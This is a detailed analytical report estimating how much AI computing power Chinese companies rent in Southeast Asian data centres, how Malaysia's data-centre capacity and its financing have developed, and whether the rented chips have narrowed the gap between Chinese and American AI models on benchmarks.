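A Chinese government figure provides a better check on ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside the country. ChinaTalk's three categories of such chips add up to 1.8 million H100e. The National Data Administration put China's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, about the speed of one H100 with 16-bit numbers, so this is about 1.6 million H100e. The two totals are close only if officials counted 16-bit operations. If they counted 8-bit ones, their figure would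 equal only about 800,000 H100e.

### Limits of 670,000 and 9 million

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (Cassia King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting as little as 670,000 H100e or as much as 9 million.

King calculated the upper limit by starting with the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. American AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million. King also excluded chips held by other buyers that don't rent them out, leaving about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent.

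The lower limit comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The range is so wide because the upper limit, 9 million, would require Chinese companies to rent every chip available to rent worldwide. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

Public reports probably miss some rentals. Tan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says Chinese companies are probably renting inside the United States too, but much less is known about it. They probably prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. ChinaTalk's Zakaria had also heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for access, but hadn't learned how many neoclouds had agreed. The lower limit could also be too high, because some reported contracts are for clusters that were not yet running.

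### Why later estimates give a smaller share

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, including 1 million rented abroad. It forecast that the total would reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports these figures, citing the South China Morning Post. Based on them, the rented share would rise from 22% in 2026 to 32% at the end of 2027.

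In The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, the French bank Natixis quotes the institute's shares as 23% and 32%. Rounding can explain the one-point difference, since 1.03 million rented H100e would appear as 1 million in a news report.

Reports disagree more about Southeast Asia's share of the rented computing power. Natixis puts it at about two-thirds. *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, puts it at 75%, but the article retells an Australian broadcaster's report and appears to call the institute it cites by two different names. Two-thirds is therefore the safer figure. For 2026, the two shares give about 670,000 and 750,000 H100e, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the total.

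The institute's estimate of rented computing power is almost the same as ChinaTalk's from April, but the rented share is lower because the institute's total is 1.8 million H100e larger. According to SANA, the institute expected Chinese-made chips to reach 1.7 million H100e by the end of 2026, 800,000 more than ChinaTalk counted. That leaves 1.9 million H100e for chips that China bought or smuggled, about a million more than ChinaTalk counted.

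Some of the extra million is probably graphics cards. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. These cards fall just under the US limits. A card just below 4,800 TPP counts as 0.3 H100e, so a million of them would add at most 300,000 H100e. Using a smuggling estimate as high as Epoch AI's would add another 200,000. The rest may be chips smuggled during 2026 and the first deliveries of H200s.

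The estimate for Chinese-made chips is also open to question. Earlier figures from the same institute, which Feith published at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 140,000 to 370,000 H100e. For China to add 800,000 H100e that year, other Chinese makers would have had to produce at least as much as Huawei.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect. If China's output in 2026 were lower than the institute assumed by the equivalent of 400,000 H100 chips, the rented share would rise from 22%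 to 24%.

In its November article, ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the rented share from more than a third to about a fifth. With 1.2 million H100e rented, a fifth implies a total of about 6 million, more than twice its April figure. A forecast by IDC and the Chinese technology group Inspur suggests a smaller total. They forecast 2,576.5 exaflops of computing power inside China in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That is about 2.6 million H100e if the forecast uses 16-bit operations, while the institute's estimate is 3.6 million.

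| Estimate | Period | Rented (H100e) | Total (H100e) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, chip count | April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| King | May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About 20% |
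| Institute for Progress, forecast | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

These estimates aren't fully independent, because they draw on many of the same news reports and on Epoch AI's data. Even so, they are stronger evidence for a rented amount of around 1 million H100e in 2026 than for any particular share. For late 2026, a share of a fifth to a quarter is more likely than a third, because both later estimates include chips that China bought or made after ChinaTalk's first count.

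Before the US began to require licences for large rentals, the institute forecast that rented chips would supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China would gain in 2027. That growth now depends on how the rule works in practice. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for permission to put 1.12 million H200s of their own in data centres they own in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives on 19 November 2026. BIS returned all the applications without a decision. The chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies could use abroad.

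### What H100e leaves out

All these figures compare chips by peak speed alone, which undervalues the H20. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference, because a chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and the H20's memory is fast. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100e here, but they provide more capacity than that for running models. Rented chips therefore probably make up a smaller share of China's inference capacity than of its H100e total.

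An H800 counts as one H100e despite its slower links to other chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) treats both data transfer and processing speed as crucial to AI work.

The unit also doesn't reflect where chips are, so ten thousand H100s spread over a hundred buildings count the same as ten thousand in one cluster. Smuggled chips may be especially hard to gather in large clusters and keep running, because Nvidia won't service them. The computing power of Chinese chips is also uncertain, because there has been little independent testing of whether they reach their advertised speeds.

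The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) also varies. ChinaTalk follows Epoch AI in counting a B200 as 2.5 H100e, while the B200's total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000 gives 2.3. For a pool of Blackwell chips, that choice changes the total by about a tenth.

### Rented chips and the share of training

The rented fifth of China's chips could account for much more than a fifth of its training. Rented clusters tend to be larger than domestic ones and contain newer chips than most Chinese companies can buy at home. When ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which it considers usable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third. Chinese companies also prefer domestic chips for inference, so Nvidia chips handle a larger share of training. If Tan is right that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly in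 Southeast Asia, those two companies did more than half of their training on rented chips.

The share of chips can also overstate the share of training, because companies rent chips for other work, such as choosing videos for TikTok users. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Some rented chips also sit idle while a new cluster starts up.

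Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that all the model training in China would need the computing power of about 128,000 Nvidia H100s, an eighth of what Chinese companies rent abroad. That may be too low, because the estimate starts from DeepSeek's V3, which took unusually little computing power to train. But even if the true need were several times higher, the rented chips could handle all of it.

The Blackwell chips that Unemployment Labs estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 equal about 5,000 to 7,000 H100e, less than 1% of the rented total. A developer could therefore gain or lose enough chips for a leading model without noticeably changing the estimates of that total.

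## How much data-centre capacity is planned in Southeast Asia, and how much is for Chinese customers?

By November 2026 Malaysia had approved data centres that would use about 23,500 megawatts of electricity, but those running in August used less than 1,400. Most published figures for the country's capacity fall between these two. The industry measures data centres by power because electricity and cooling limit how many machines a building can hold. Across Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, about a third of the capacity in operation has known links to China, and only part of that runs AI chips.

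### Why developers chose Malaysia and its neighbours

Singapore was the region's data-centre hub long before the AI boom. It has a very stable power supply and Southeast Asia's densest network of undersea cables, according to the *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026) by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres because of their land, water and energy use. It lifted the pause in 2022 but still accepts projects selectively, according to pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026). Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, and to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Signals travel between Johor and Singapore in milliseconds, so companies can serve Singaporean customers from Johor.

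Running a data centre in Malaysia also cost about 30% less than in Singapore, according to a 2025 estimate by Alex Liew, chairman of the technology trade association Pikom, reported by Malay Mail. More than 20 international cables connect Malaysia, and a fast-track scheme can supply a site with electricity in as little as 12 months, compared with three to five years in the major Asia-Pacific hubs. Indonesia offers tax relief in special economic zones, and Thailand offers it while also allowing full foreign ownership.

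Chinese companies had another reason to come, because landlords in these countries could legally buy American chips. The US chip controls probably added a large group of Chinese customers to a market that was already growing. They can't have started the boom, since Singapore's pause on new data centres began three years before them. American companies moved to Malaysia too, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have committed more than $16.5 billion there, according to the Malaysian investment bank Kenanga (2026).

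Some of Malaysia's advantages are shrinking. The credit-rating agency S&P reported in July 2026 that new tariffs had raised data centres' electricity costs by an estimated 5% to 15%, and that water prices had risen by 30% to 50% in the main hubs. Johor has banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Residents there held the country's first protests against a data centre. Problems with water and electricity could therefore slow construction, whatever the US government does.

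### Malaysia's capacity, from proposals to electricity use

| What the figure counts | Megawatts | Projects | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1,374 | Not given | August 2026 |
| Contracted demand | 2,346 | Not given | August 2026 |
| Completed sites, at their maximum | 4,500 | 36 | July 2026 |
| Sites under construction | 3,700 | 23 | May 2026 |
| Supply agreements with the utility TNB | 8,300 | 59 | July 2026 |
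| Electricity supply secured, by Kenanga's count | 12,300 | Not given | November 2026 |
| Approved sites, at their maximum | 23,500 | 117 | November 2026 |
| Completed, under construction and planned | 33,800 | 138 | May 2026 |

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the country's 117 approved data centres would need up to 23,500 megawatts "upon completion", according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. Only 55 were operating, and the other 62 ranged from plans to building sites. The maximum works out to about 200 megawatts per approved centre, while the operating centres used an average of about 25 megawatts each in August.

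Kenanga's figure of 12,300 megawatts, reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), covers projects with a secured electricity supply. If these are all among the 117 approved, the other approved projects total about 11,200 megawatts and have no secured supply. Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the main electricity utility, had signed supply agreements for 8,300 megawatts by July, according to Business Today's *TNB Locks In Growth Securing 59 Data Centre Projects With 8.3GW Capacity* (2026). This almost equals the combined capacity of TNB's completed sites and those under construction. The extra 4,000 megawatts in Kenanga's count may be agreements signed after July, supply from other utilities, or commitments short of a signed contract.

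The largest total includes proposals. In May, TNB counted 79 projects in planning, totalling about 25,600 megawatts, according to Bernama's *TNB* (2026). Completed sites and those under construction bring the total to 138 projects, 21 more than the government had approved by November. The extra 21, with about 10,000 megawatts, are probably proposals that still needed approval, as the government was reviewing 24 new applications in October.

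Completed sites are also far from full. Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament in October that data centres had contracted for 2,346 megawatts by August and were using 59% of it, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例* (2026). He explained that operators' estimates in their applications don't necessarily match their later use. But use is growing fast. It was 850 megawatts in 2025, and Kenanga says the load had grown sixfold since early 2024.

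Operators have had good reason to reserve more power than they need. A person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that reserving early fixes the price, and that the profit from later AI demand could outweigh the penalty for leaving the power unused (*Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026). The penalty is small. Operators that use less than 85% of their declared demand in the first four years pay 8.50 ringgit ($2.07) a month for each kilowatt of the shortfall, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters 'reset mode' as resource, funding realities bite*. A site that declares 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay at most about $100,000 a month. In October Johari said that operators would have to pay for all the electricity they contract, which should discourage them from reserving too much.

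Malaysia's government doesn't seem to expect all the approved centres to reach their maximum. It forecasts that data centres will use about 2,500 megawatts in 2027, or 11% of national demand of 22,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. Its forecast for 2050 is about 10,500 megawatts, or 21% of 49,800 megawatts, which is still less than half of the approved total.

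TNB puts Johor's share of Malaysia's data-centre capacity under supply agreements at 68%, or about 5,600 megawatts, and CAICT puts its share of national capacity at more than 70%. The government's data-centre task force had approved 27 projects by July 2026, 16 of them in Johor. Only one of the 27 was operating, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026).

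### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

CAICT estimates that in 2025 Singapore had more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity, Malaysia 1,063, Indonesia 900 and Thailand 620, or about 4,000 in total. Only Singapore's figure comes directly from its government. CAICT projected the figures for Malaysia and Indonesia from 2024 statistics, using each country's usual growth rate, and estimated Thailand's from investment there. The Malaysian figure is plausible, since it lies between the 850 megawatts that data centres used that year and the 1,550 that S&P gives as approved capacity.

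Singapore has little spare land or power, so it packs equipment densely and encourages companies to build in Johor. Indonesia's data centres mainly serve its own population of nearly 280 million. Over 80% of the country's capacity is in Jakarta, but new investment is spreading to West Java and Batam.

Kok and Latiff give a much larger figure for Thailand than CAICT does: 42 data centres with 3,400 megawatts as of February 2026. Most of these were probably still plans, because their number and the investment in them, about $23 billion, are close to those for projects that Thailand had recently approved. It approved 36 projects worth about $23 billion in 2025 and at least seven more in January 2026, according to Asia Sentinel's *Southeast Asia’s Race For Data Farms Stresses Resources* (2026).

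In September 2025, Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the data-centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets, according to figures from the consultancy DC Byte in The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025).

### From megawatts to chips

Aolani, for example, plans a cluster for ByteDance with 36,000 chips in 500 racks. Each rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts at full load, so the racks need about 65 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. The ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use is called its power usage effectiveness. Johor allows a ratio of up to 1.8, while Singapore's standard is 1.25. At 1.25, the cluster would need about 81 megawatts, close to the 80 that Aolani said it had committed to in Malaysia. This works out to about 2.25 kilowatts per chip.

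The 65 megawatts for the racks is about half a percent of Malaysia's secured supply of 12,300 megawatts. Dividing all of that supply among AI chips would give an implausibly high count, because secured power is an upper limit for years ahead and much of it will go to other equipment. At 2.25 kilowatts each, it could power 5.5 million chips, or about 12.6 million H100e. That is more than 60% of all the computing power that chip makers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, by King's estimate.

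Actual electricity use gives a better limit. The 1,374 megawatts that Malaysia's data centres used in August 2026 could run about 610,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.4 million H100e, if the centres did nothing else. But they also store files, host online shops and serve videos. In a September 2025 McKinsey survey, companies across Asia-Pacific said AI made up only around 30% of their data-centre work (*Beyond the spillover*, 2026). If AI also used 30% of the electricity in Malaysia's data centres, it would power about 420,000 H100e. The true share is probably higher, because Johor has so many new data centres designed for AI.

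ChinaTalk estimates that sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added 700,000 H100e between January and October. By the same conversion, this would need about 685 megawatts at full load if the chips were all Blackwells. Malaysia's data centres used only 524 megawatts more in August than the 2025 figure, and that increase includes use by American cloud companies and ordinary computing. Even allowing for some further growth in September and October, many of the new chips were probably idle or not yet installed, or the estimate is too high.

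Electricity data can't show how many chips a particular site has, because older chips use more power for the same computing and ordinary processors draw power too. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's view that counting chips from power use alone is "virtually impossible". Malaysia's planned disclosure law would help because it covers GPU imports as well as power use.

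### The share with links to China

Natixis estimated in November 2026 that 32% of live data-centre capacity in the four countries was linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, according to The Business Times.

If the unknown tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, the Chinese share would be about 46% (32 divided by 69). The true share could be higher, because some Chinese companies rent through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, or lower, because small local businesses also attract little attention.

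Much is unknown about who uses Southeast Asia's data centres because 84% of them are colocation sites, whose landlords rarely publish a list of tenants. Companies build only the other 16% for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States.

Chinese customers' share is more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand but only about 15% in Singapore. If Natixis's 32% applies to CAICT's 4,000 megawatts, Chinese customers would account for about 1,300 megawatts, or about 2,500 at Natixis's upper limit. These figures are rough because the two organisations may count capacity differently. They also include capacity for TikTok videos and online shopping, so they don't measure AI capacity alone.

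Claims about ByteDance's share of data-centre capacity are hard to reconcile. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that it leased about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. Johor has roughly two-thirds of Malaysia's capacity, so ByteDance alone would have about 60% of the country's total. The 90% figure is more believable if it refers only to AI chips. A source familiar with the developer DayOne told the same newspaper that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's 2,300 megawatts of customer bookings and used the space for ordinary processors.

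ChinaTalk, by contrast, takes ByteDance to be the customer that provides 69% of DayOne's revenue. Both figures could be right, because bookings include buildings that don't earn rent yet. The DayOne source also said that four of its five largest customers were from outside Asia, including Oracle. But Oracle rents chips to ByteDance, so a tenant list can show an American company when the user is Chinese. Natixis would miss such cases unless it also checked who uses the chips.

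McKinsey's split of demand looks similar to Natixis's. McKinsey attributes 70% of the demand from very large cloud and internet companies in East and Southeast Asia, excluding mainland China, to Western providers and 30% to Chinese ones. But it covers a wider area than Natixis, including Japan, and leaves out smaller tenants. It also doesn't explain how it treats Chinese customers of Western clouds. In both estimates, Chinese companies are a large minority of the market, but neither estimate confirms the other's exact figures.

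The nationality of a data centre's investors does not reliably show who uses it. TNB says that about 72% of data-centre investment in Malaysia comes from the United States and Singapore. ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of both DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, which are based in Singapore. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, owns Bridge.

### Who lends the money

A landlord typically borrows to build the data centre, and a neocloud borrows to buy chips. Both expect to repay the loans from the tenant's rent. Natixis counted $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) made since 2023 for Southeast Asian data centres. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of this, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Natixis could not identify the rest.

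Chinese banks also lend to the tenants. Fifteen banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance for data centres in the region, according to Natixis. This loan must be separate from the $48 billion, because Chinese banks' share of that total is 12%, or less than $6 billion.

Only $3.6 billion of the $48 billion is loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects with Chinese owners and tenants, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. That figure probably understates how much lending depends on Chinese customers, because Bridge alone was seeking $6.6 billion when the new US licence rule made banks hesitate in November 2026.

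| Borrower | Loan | Reported user and location | Position in late November or early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance and others, Malaysia | Some lenders delaying |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | No user named, Indonesia | Signed in September, no money drawn |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance, Malaysia | Several banks reconsidering |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba and others, Malaysia | One bank has declined |
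| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent, Thailand | At least one fund has declined |

Indosat, INF Tech's landlord in Jakarta, is developing a neocloud called Zankore with Nokia and Nvidia. Zankore's lenders want to know whether the chips can legally enter Indonesia and whether Zankore may rent out remote access to them. Most of these details come from unnamed people cited in *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times.

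### What happens when a Chinese tenant leaves?

A neocloud that funds a B200 cluster mostly with debt must rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, according to a calculation by the data-centre company American Compute. Suppose a full cluster earns 49% of its rent from a Chinese customer, the most that Nvidia's cap allows its cloud partners. If that customer leaves and nobody replaces it, the cluster is 51% full and, at the same prices, its income covers less than two-thirds of its costs.

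A data-centre operator that loses a major customer may still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest, says Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore. In Malaysia, TNB's data-centre customers have five-year contracts that require them to pay whether or not they use the electricity.

Lenders often secure their loans on customers' contracts, and sometimes on the chips as well. But if the US government refuses a licence, the contract may stop producing rent, and the chips may be hard to rent or sell to anyone else. Lenders have therefore recently asked for large termination fees, higher upfront payments or early repayment, according to The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes*. One proposed term would require GMI Cloud to repay its whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a list of restricted companies. GMI Cloud would then owe the money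 just as it lost Tencent as a customer.

Data-centre owners may lose more than banks do, because data centres make up only an estimated 3% to 5% of lending at Singapore's three largest banks. American private-equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and were considering selling all four in 2026. Natixis expects buyers to pay less for operators that depend on Chinese tenants. DayOne has postponed listing its shares in the United States.

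American companies may fill some of the space. Kenanga expects demand in Malaysia to stay strong but shift towards them. Lending across Asia-Pacific had already reached $36.9 billion for 2026 by early December, 45% more than in 2025. The former project manager in Shanghai was much more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Even half of Malaysia's 12,300 megawatts would be more than four times what its data centres used in August.

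## Has rented computing power made Chinese models better?

Rented computing power has probably improved the models of companies that train mainly on rented chips, such as Moonshot AI, but nobody has measured by how much. It is plausible that renting gives a developer more chips, that more chips allow larger or more frequent training runs, and that those runs produce better models. But over the same period Chinese developers also improved their methods, used Nvidia chips from other sources and, according to American companies and officials, trained on the answers of American models.

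### How far behind are Chinese models?

The broadest independent tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the best American ones.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 the leading model on this index has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Recent figures are close to the average. An Epoch report put Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months for late 2026.

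The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. For its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each field counted equally. CAISI then applied a method from school testing, which estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

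p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

V4-Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. It scored 800 on CAISI's published capability scale, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and an extra 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were therefore about 14 times as high as V4-Pro's.

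CAISI's latest overall measurement found a gap of six months, down from eight. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The smaller gap may reflect one good release from a different company, so it isn't yet a trend.

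Developers' own figures are more favourable. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro matched American models released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have used to train their models. V4-Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

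That difference helps explain why some reports describe the gap as almost closed. Top Chinese models trailed by 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These percentages compare test scores, and two models that both answer most questions correctly will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. The Bloomberg figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench, where only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

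Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but newer American models had pushed it to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on that index, with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which accounts for some of the difference.

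### Did the gap narrow as offshore training grew?

Sources told the Financial Times that offshore training had risen steadily since April 2025. If the extra chips had a large and quick effect, Chinese models should have gained on American ones over the following year. The table compares the best Chinese model at each of six dates with a leading American model available at the time, using scores and computing estimates from Epoch AI.

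| Date | Best Chinese model | Score | Leading US model and score | Gap in points | Operations used to train the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | o1, 142.7 | 3 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 142.2 | o3, 147.3 | 5 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, updated | 145.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
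| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6 | No estimate |

The gap was about three points in January 2025 and about six in April 2026. This increase could be noise, because each score has a margin of error of several points and the January 2025 scores come from other editions of the index, which can differ by more than two points for the same model. Still, the figures don't support the idea that China was catching up.

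The gap was smallest in July 2025, for a model from Alibaba, one of the two companies that reportedly trained in Southeast Asia. But Alibaba had published the original version of that model in April, so its pre-training came before most of the reported increase.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, six points is about five months of progress. This conversion is rough because scores jump when new models come out. Epoch also found that in early 2026 the best models with public weights, most of which are Chinese, were on average eight points behind the best closed models. Eight points would be about seven months at the same rate, but Epoch measured the delay directly and found it was four months.

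The gap did shrink in cybersecurity. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models with public weights were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 tests of specific hacking skills, so the finding may not apply to other abilities.

Neither result shows much about the effect of renting, because the gap also depends on what American developers do. They were adding chips very quickly, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. A steady gap could mean that rented chips made no difference, or that Chinese companies needed them to keep up.

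The timing is also vague. The Financial Times's sources gave no chip numbers, and it can take more than a year to go from signing a lease to finishing a model. In Jakarta, technicians were still installing INF Tech's cluster more than a year after negotiations began. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that more than half of the computing power Chinese companies were renting by autumn 2026 had arrived that year, too late to affect most of the models in the table. The United States also restricted the H20 in April 2025, when developers everywhere were learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

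### Did more chips lead to larger training runs?

Training runs for the leading Chinese models didn't grow much in 2025. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 45% more operations than training DeepSeek-R1, by Epoch's estimates, and Kimi K2.5 scored nine points higher. Most of that improvement must have come from something other than the extra computing. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better score. Epoch speculatively estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, more than 80 times as many as Kimi K2.5 took, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

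These estimates don't cover everything a developer does with its chips. Before the final run, researchers test ideas on many smaller models, and much of the work now comes after pre-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in which post-training grows from about 5% of their computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. If Chinese developers have moved even partly in the same direction, extra chips could improve their models without a larger pre-training run.

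Extra chips could also allow more frequent releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, with smaller updates in between. An update usually starts from an existing model and needs far less computing power than training a new one.

Kimi K3 is the best example of a larger run. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses 104 billion for each word, according to NVIDIA. It is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out. A common rule is that training takes six operations per active weight for every word or part of a word in the training data. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights at a time, and Epoch's estimate for it implies about 30 trillion words and word parts. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of text, the run took

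6 × (104 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

or a little over three times as many as K2.5.

Moonshot very likely trained K3 on rented chips. K3's weights carry traces of Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally buy. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The reports don't name the data centre where Moonshot trained K3.

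K3 was also better than earlier Chinese models, at least in cybersecurity, the field where governments have tested it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a test of building attacks on browser software, while GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

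Commentators disagree about how big an advance K3 was. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it cut the American lead from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and credits Moonshot with scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training exercises. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* says that K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and that its practical performance was about as expected for its size. But that trend rises steadily, and by mid-2026 Moonshot may have needed a training run three times as large to stay on it.

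A company's total chip rentals seem to be a poor guide to the quality of its models. ByteDance appears to rent the most chips of any Chinese company, but the models that led the tests described here came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. This is weak evidence, because CAISI concentrates on models with public weights and ByteDance uses many of its chips for video apps and customers.

### Better methods and other chips

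Better methods have had a very large effect. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI trained the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than three years later, used a fifth as many and scored 20 points higher. Part of the gain comes from designs like K3's, which use only a small share of the weights for each word and so need much less arithmetic. Better data and training models to reason also contributed. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg estimate, attributes China's recent progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese hardware.

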